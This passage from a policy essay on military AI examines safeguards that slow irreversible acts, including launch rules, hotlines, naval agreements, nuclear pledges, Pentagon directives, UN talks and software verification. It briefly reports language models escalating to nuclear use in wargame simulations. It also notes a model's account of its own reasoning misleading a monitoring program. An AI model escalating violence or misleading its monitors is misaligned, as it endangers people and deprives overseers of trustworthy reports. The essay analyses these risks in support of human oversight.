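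Newer models have superseded the ones in these studies, and it is hard to tell from the published results whether the successors escalate less. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in Rivera and colleagues' simulation and GPT-5.2 did in Payne's, but the rules of the two games differed too much for this to establish a trend. Payne has put his code online, and Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios and prompts, so other researchers could run the same tests on each new model before an armed force uses it.

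## Safeguards that preserve time for correction

Armed forces guarded against mistaken irreversible acts long before they used AI. Some of their safeguards slow the final step or improve the information behind it, while others help two governments stop an exchange that neither wants. The evidence that these safeguards work is mixed, and most of it comes from nuclear forces and navies.

### Slowing the irreversible step

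To launch a missile, two officers in an American bunker have to turn their keys at the same time, and a second crew in another bunker normally has to do the same. This protects well against one officer who is unstable or careless. It does little against a false warning, because the officers check whether the order is genuine, not whether the attack is. The rule also doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

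Supporters of such rules often cite the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. By some accounts its captain, who was out of contact with Moscow and thought war might have begun, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing. If the story is right, Arkhipov had no better information than the captain and helped only because he was willing to disagree.

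Adding more checkers does not always make checks more thorough. In August 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew believed were unarmed. Several people were supposed to inspect the missiles before take-off, but they skipped the checks or did them badly, and for about a day and a half nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. Each person may have felt safe skipping a step because someone else was supposed to look too.

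Requiring confirmation from two kinds of sensor can catch false warnings that a second officer cannot detect. American warning crews look for agreement between satellites, which detect the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars, which detect the missiles themselves. Sunlight on clouds can fool the satellites but not the radars. Checks of this kind exposed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, so the evidence for this safeguard is better than for most.

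Confirmation takes time, though. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in 12 minutes, so even if radars confirmed it after five, leaders would have only seven left to decide. An attacker might also destroy the radars first, so a lack of radar confirmation would not mean that there was no attack.

Some weapons let people change their minds after launch. Controllers can redirect recent versions of the Tomahawk missile in flight through a satellite link, but this helps only if someone discovers the mistake in time. The database entry for the school in Minab went uncorrected for almost seven years, and a 20-minute flight would have added only 20 minutes to that. Nuclear missiles have no such link. The United States fits self-destruct mechanisms to its test missiles but not to those it keeps ready for war, because an enemy who learned the command could destroy the whole force in flight.

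A weapon can also be designed to disarm itself after a set time. International rules on landmines scattered by aircraft or artillery require at least 90% of anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allow no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. A drone that searches for targets could have a similar time limit, measured in hours instead of months. This would limit how long the drone could go on making mistakes after losing contact with its operator, though it would not prevent the first one.

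### Checking where the information came from

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. They relied mainly on about a hundred reports from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. A reviewer who counted original sources instead of reports would have seen how little evidence the agencies had.

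Chatbots make this mistake easier to make, because an analyst can turn one doubtful answer into a polished report in seconds, and other analysts can then cite it. The false report about the Chinese ship had started to spread this way before someone went back to the evidence.

A label saying that AI helped to write a report might have prompted that check sooner. But labels lose much of their value once most reports carry one. Suppose a headquarters receives 100 reports a day and has time to check ten against their sources. Staff can check every labelled report if there are only ten, but if there are 90, the label barely helps them choose. Linking each important claim to its source document would be more useful. Anyone who received the report on the ship could then have opened the cargo list. There seems to be no published test of whether such labels or links change what officers do.

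In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose stricter rules for software that suggests targets. The Pentagon would name one person as accountable for each attack that uses the software, and people would carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage. If each review took 20 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets at three stages would take 1,000 hours of work. Fifty people could do this in 20 hours each, so the rule could be followed even in a large opening attack, but a staff of five could not finish in two days.

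They also want the software to keep readable records of its reasoning. These records would help investigators, but reviewers should not treat them as an independent check, since a model's account of its own reasoning misled Anthropic's monitoring program. The tools Palantir added to Maven after Minab are closer to what a reviewer needs because they look for contradictions in the intelligence itself.

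### Interrupting exchanges between states

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A teleprinter hotline set up in 1963 cut such delays to minutes. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, during their war with Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate the attack. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

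A hotline helps only if both governments use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defense minister had declined a call from the American defense secretary. India had a military hotline to Pakistan in 2022 but was still slow to explain its stray missile.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to prevent dangerous encounters between Soviet and American warships, which had been following each other at close range, pointing guns at each other and occasionally colliding. It required crews to keep clear of each other, signal what they were about to do and refrain from simulating attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

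According to figures that naval historians often quote, dangerous encounters fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Some of that fall may have been due to better relations between the two countries for much of the 1970s. The agreement also could not stop deliberate collisions, as when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. Horowitz's judgment that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly", seems about right.

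Horowitz proposes a similar agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Governments would share information about the AI-enabled systems they had deployed and have a channel for reporting accidents to each other. This could be valuable because it is hard to convince a rival that a software fault was not a deliberate act. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, when governments have more reason to be open.

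The comparison with 1972 is imperfect because a captain could see whether a Soviet ship had aimed its guns, but, as Horowitz acknowledges, nobody can tell from outside how much a drone decides for itself. An agreement might work better if it regulated what both sides can see, such as how close an uncrewed boat may come to a crewed warship. Even that would not help in an exchange that is over in seconds. For that, both sides would have to build automatic pauses into their systems beforehand, like the trading halts in stock markets.

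### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states as having promised human control of nuclear use: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on the list. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement matters because it came from two rivals, but it set up no inspections and covered only the decision itself, not the warning systems that would inform it.

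An American pledge of 2022 went further, promising that people would stay involved in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover software that reads satellite data. Guidance issued under a Biden memorandum of 2024 turned the pledge into a rule for government agencies. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and its annex is classified. Congress had separately declared in the defence act for 2025 that it was American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

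No government has yet faced a crisis in which breaking such a pledge would have helped it, so it is hard to say whether these pledges work. The states whose pledges would matter most are also likely to be less willing to sign. Horowitz expects this of states that doubt their forces would survive a first strike, since automatic retaliation is most attractive to them.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

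The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American rule on autonomous weapons, requires room for human judgment. It also requires designers to build weapons that finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Senior officials are supposed to review certain weapons before engineers develop them and again before troops receive them.

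The directive sensibly exempts many defensive systems from that review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists supervised systems that protect bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they fire at objects, not people, and others that defend crewed vehicles and ships.

It is less clear how often the review happens. Breaking Defense reported after the 2023 revision that no programme was known to have required it. Either no weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review, as the deputy secretary can in cases of urgent military need. A later law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The public learns much less, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise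 autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, does not cover decision-support systems, though machine speed matters a great deal in both. Its review would therefore not have applied to Maven or to the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to amend the directive to cover decision-support systems.

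Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The 2023 rules may therefore have already changed. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid revision could pose to American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

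### The UN talks

On 4 September 2026, a UN group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The elements require human control and judgment, which people may exercise before an attack as well as during it. The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from a preparatory meeting a week later, records conflicting views of the result. Russia saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In another UN transcript, Turkey says the text should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

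In August, the ICRC welcomed the draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) as capturing much of what the group had discussed, but after the November conference it regretted a missed opportunity. The month before the conference, 163 states had called in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

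About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The experts drafting an instrument over the next two years will also recommend whether it should be binding. Even if it is, a text like the September one would mainly protect judgment before launch and would not oblige anyone to preserve time for correction afterwards.

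### The American case for speed

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth treated military AI as a race and argued that the United States runs a greater risk by moving too slowly than by fielding imperfectly aligned systems, which do not always do what their users intend. Trump gave related reasons in his June memorandum, blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and saying that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum also requires American systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

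The Pentagon's September memo on counter-drone equipment applies the same reasoning to approvals. ExecutiveGov reports that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take ten days once officials have the information they need, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If officials haven't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. These rules make it harder to delay out of habit, but they also make rejecting a request more work than approving it.

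*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. The headquarters should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, Hegseth is expected to delegate existing authorities where needed, according to the memo.

The case for buying counter-drone equipment quickly is strong, because a base that waits a year for a jammer may lose people in the meantime, and the jammer's effects are easy to reverse. Buying quickly does not require firing quickly. An army could receive new targeting software within weeks and still take an hour to check each building before striking it. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the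 Pentagon's announcement, the memo does not change the rules on operational use. Faster buying becomes dangerous if it means less testing, because testing is when engineers have the most time to find a fault.

### When the final approval comes too late

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) reject the usual promise that no machine will kill without human approval. They argue that by the time someone is asked to approve a strike, the software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving few options. Requiring approval for every earlier step would give up the speed that made the software attractive. They propose building the commander's intentions into the software from the start.

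A commander might decide a week before an operation that no weapon may strike within 300 metres of a known school, that a drone which loses contact must fly home, and that nobody may board a foreign ship on the evidence of a single source. People can debate such rules without time pressure, and the rules then apply to thousands of decisions without delaying them.

Judgments made in advance, however, can't catch factual mistakes. A rule protecting known schools would not have protected the one in Minab, because the database listed it as a military facility. Nor can a rule take account of a bus that arrives days after the rule was written. A final review is therefore still worthwhile if the reviewer has current evidence and enough time to use it. Without them, the approval is close to a formality, as Annett and Giordano argue.

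### Whether an enemy can exploit the delay

Delaying every military action would be a bad policy. If an enemy learns that an army always takes ten minutes to approve a strike on a rocket launcher, the launcher's crew will fire and drive away before the ten minutes are up. The usual alternative, delaying only acts that cannot be undone, would still delay almost every missile strike, because hardly any can be undone. A better rule would also account for what the army loses by waiting.

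Suppose a force takes 1,000 actions in a day. Of these, 900 are reversible, such as jamming a radio or moving a surveillance drone. Another 80 are shots at targets that would escape or hit back during a delay. The remaining 20 are strikes on fixed buildings or boardings of slow ships. Reviewing every action for half an hour would take 500 hours of staff time, while reviewing only these strikes and boardings would take ten. An enemy could gain little from those delays. People might leave a building in that half-hour, but the building would still be there.

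Some of the 80 urgent shots will still be mistakes, and reducing those requires better sensors and training. Commanders may also be tempted to call everything urgent. A force could discourage this by making them record the reason each time and having someone review the records afterwards, much as Congress is now told about waivers of Directive 3000.09.

Nuclear forces are a special case, because how long a government can safely wait depends mainly on whether its weapons would survive an attack.

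### Promises about software

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains why an agreement on military AI would be harder to check than one on missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because their warheads were arranged differently, and both governments could accept the reading. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept about what a network will do.

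A copy of the software would not be conclusive either. Even if inspectors watched a drone ask for permission a hundred times, its owner could load a different program the day after they left. Governments also have reason to refuse such tests. Horowitz warns that openness could reveal what a system can do or help a rival make its own more reliable. He suggests starting with safety techniques that, like coded locks on nuclear weapons, do not improve performance, but admits it is unclear how this would work for AI.

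Verification was never enough on its own to preserve limits on missiles. The United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear warheads expired in February 2026. The Incidents at Sea Agreement had no inspectors, but each navy could see what the other's ships were doing, and neither wanted an accidental war.

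Governments could write agreements about things that outsiders can observe or measure. Two governments could keep their armed swarms a fixed distance apart, which would add minutes to any exchange regardless of the software. If the drones fly at 50 metres a second, a gap of 60 kilometres gives 20 minutes' warning. The governments could also limit battery capacity so that drones can't fly for more than a few hours, since an inspector can test a battery. Neither measure would help with attacks on computer networks, where distance hardly matters and attackers have strong reasons to keep their tools secret.
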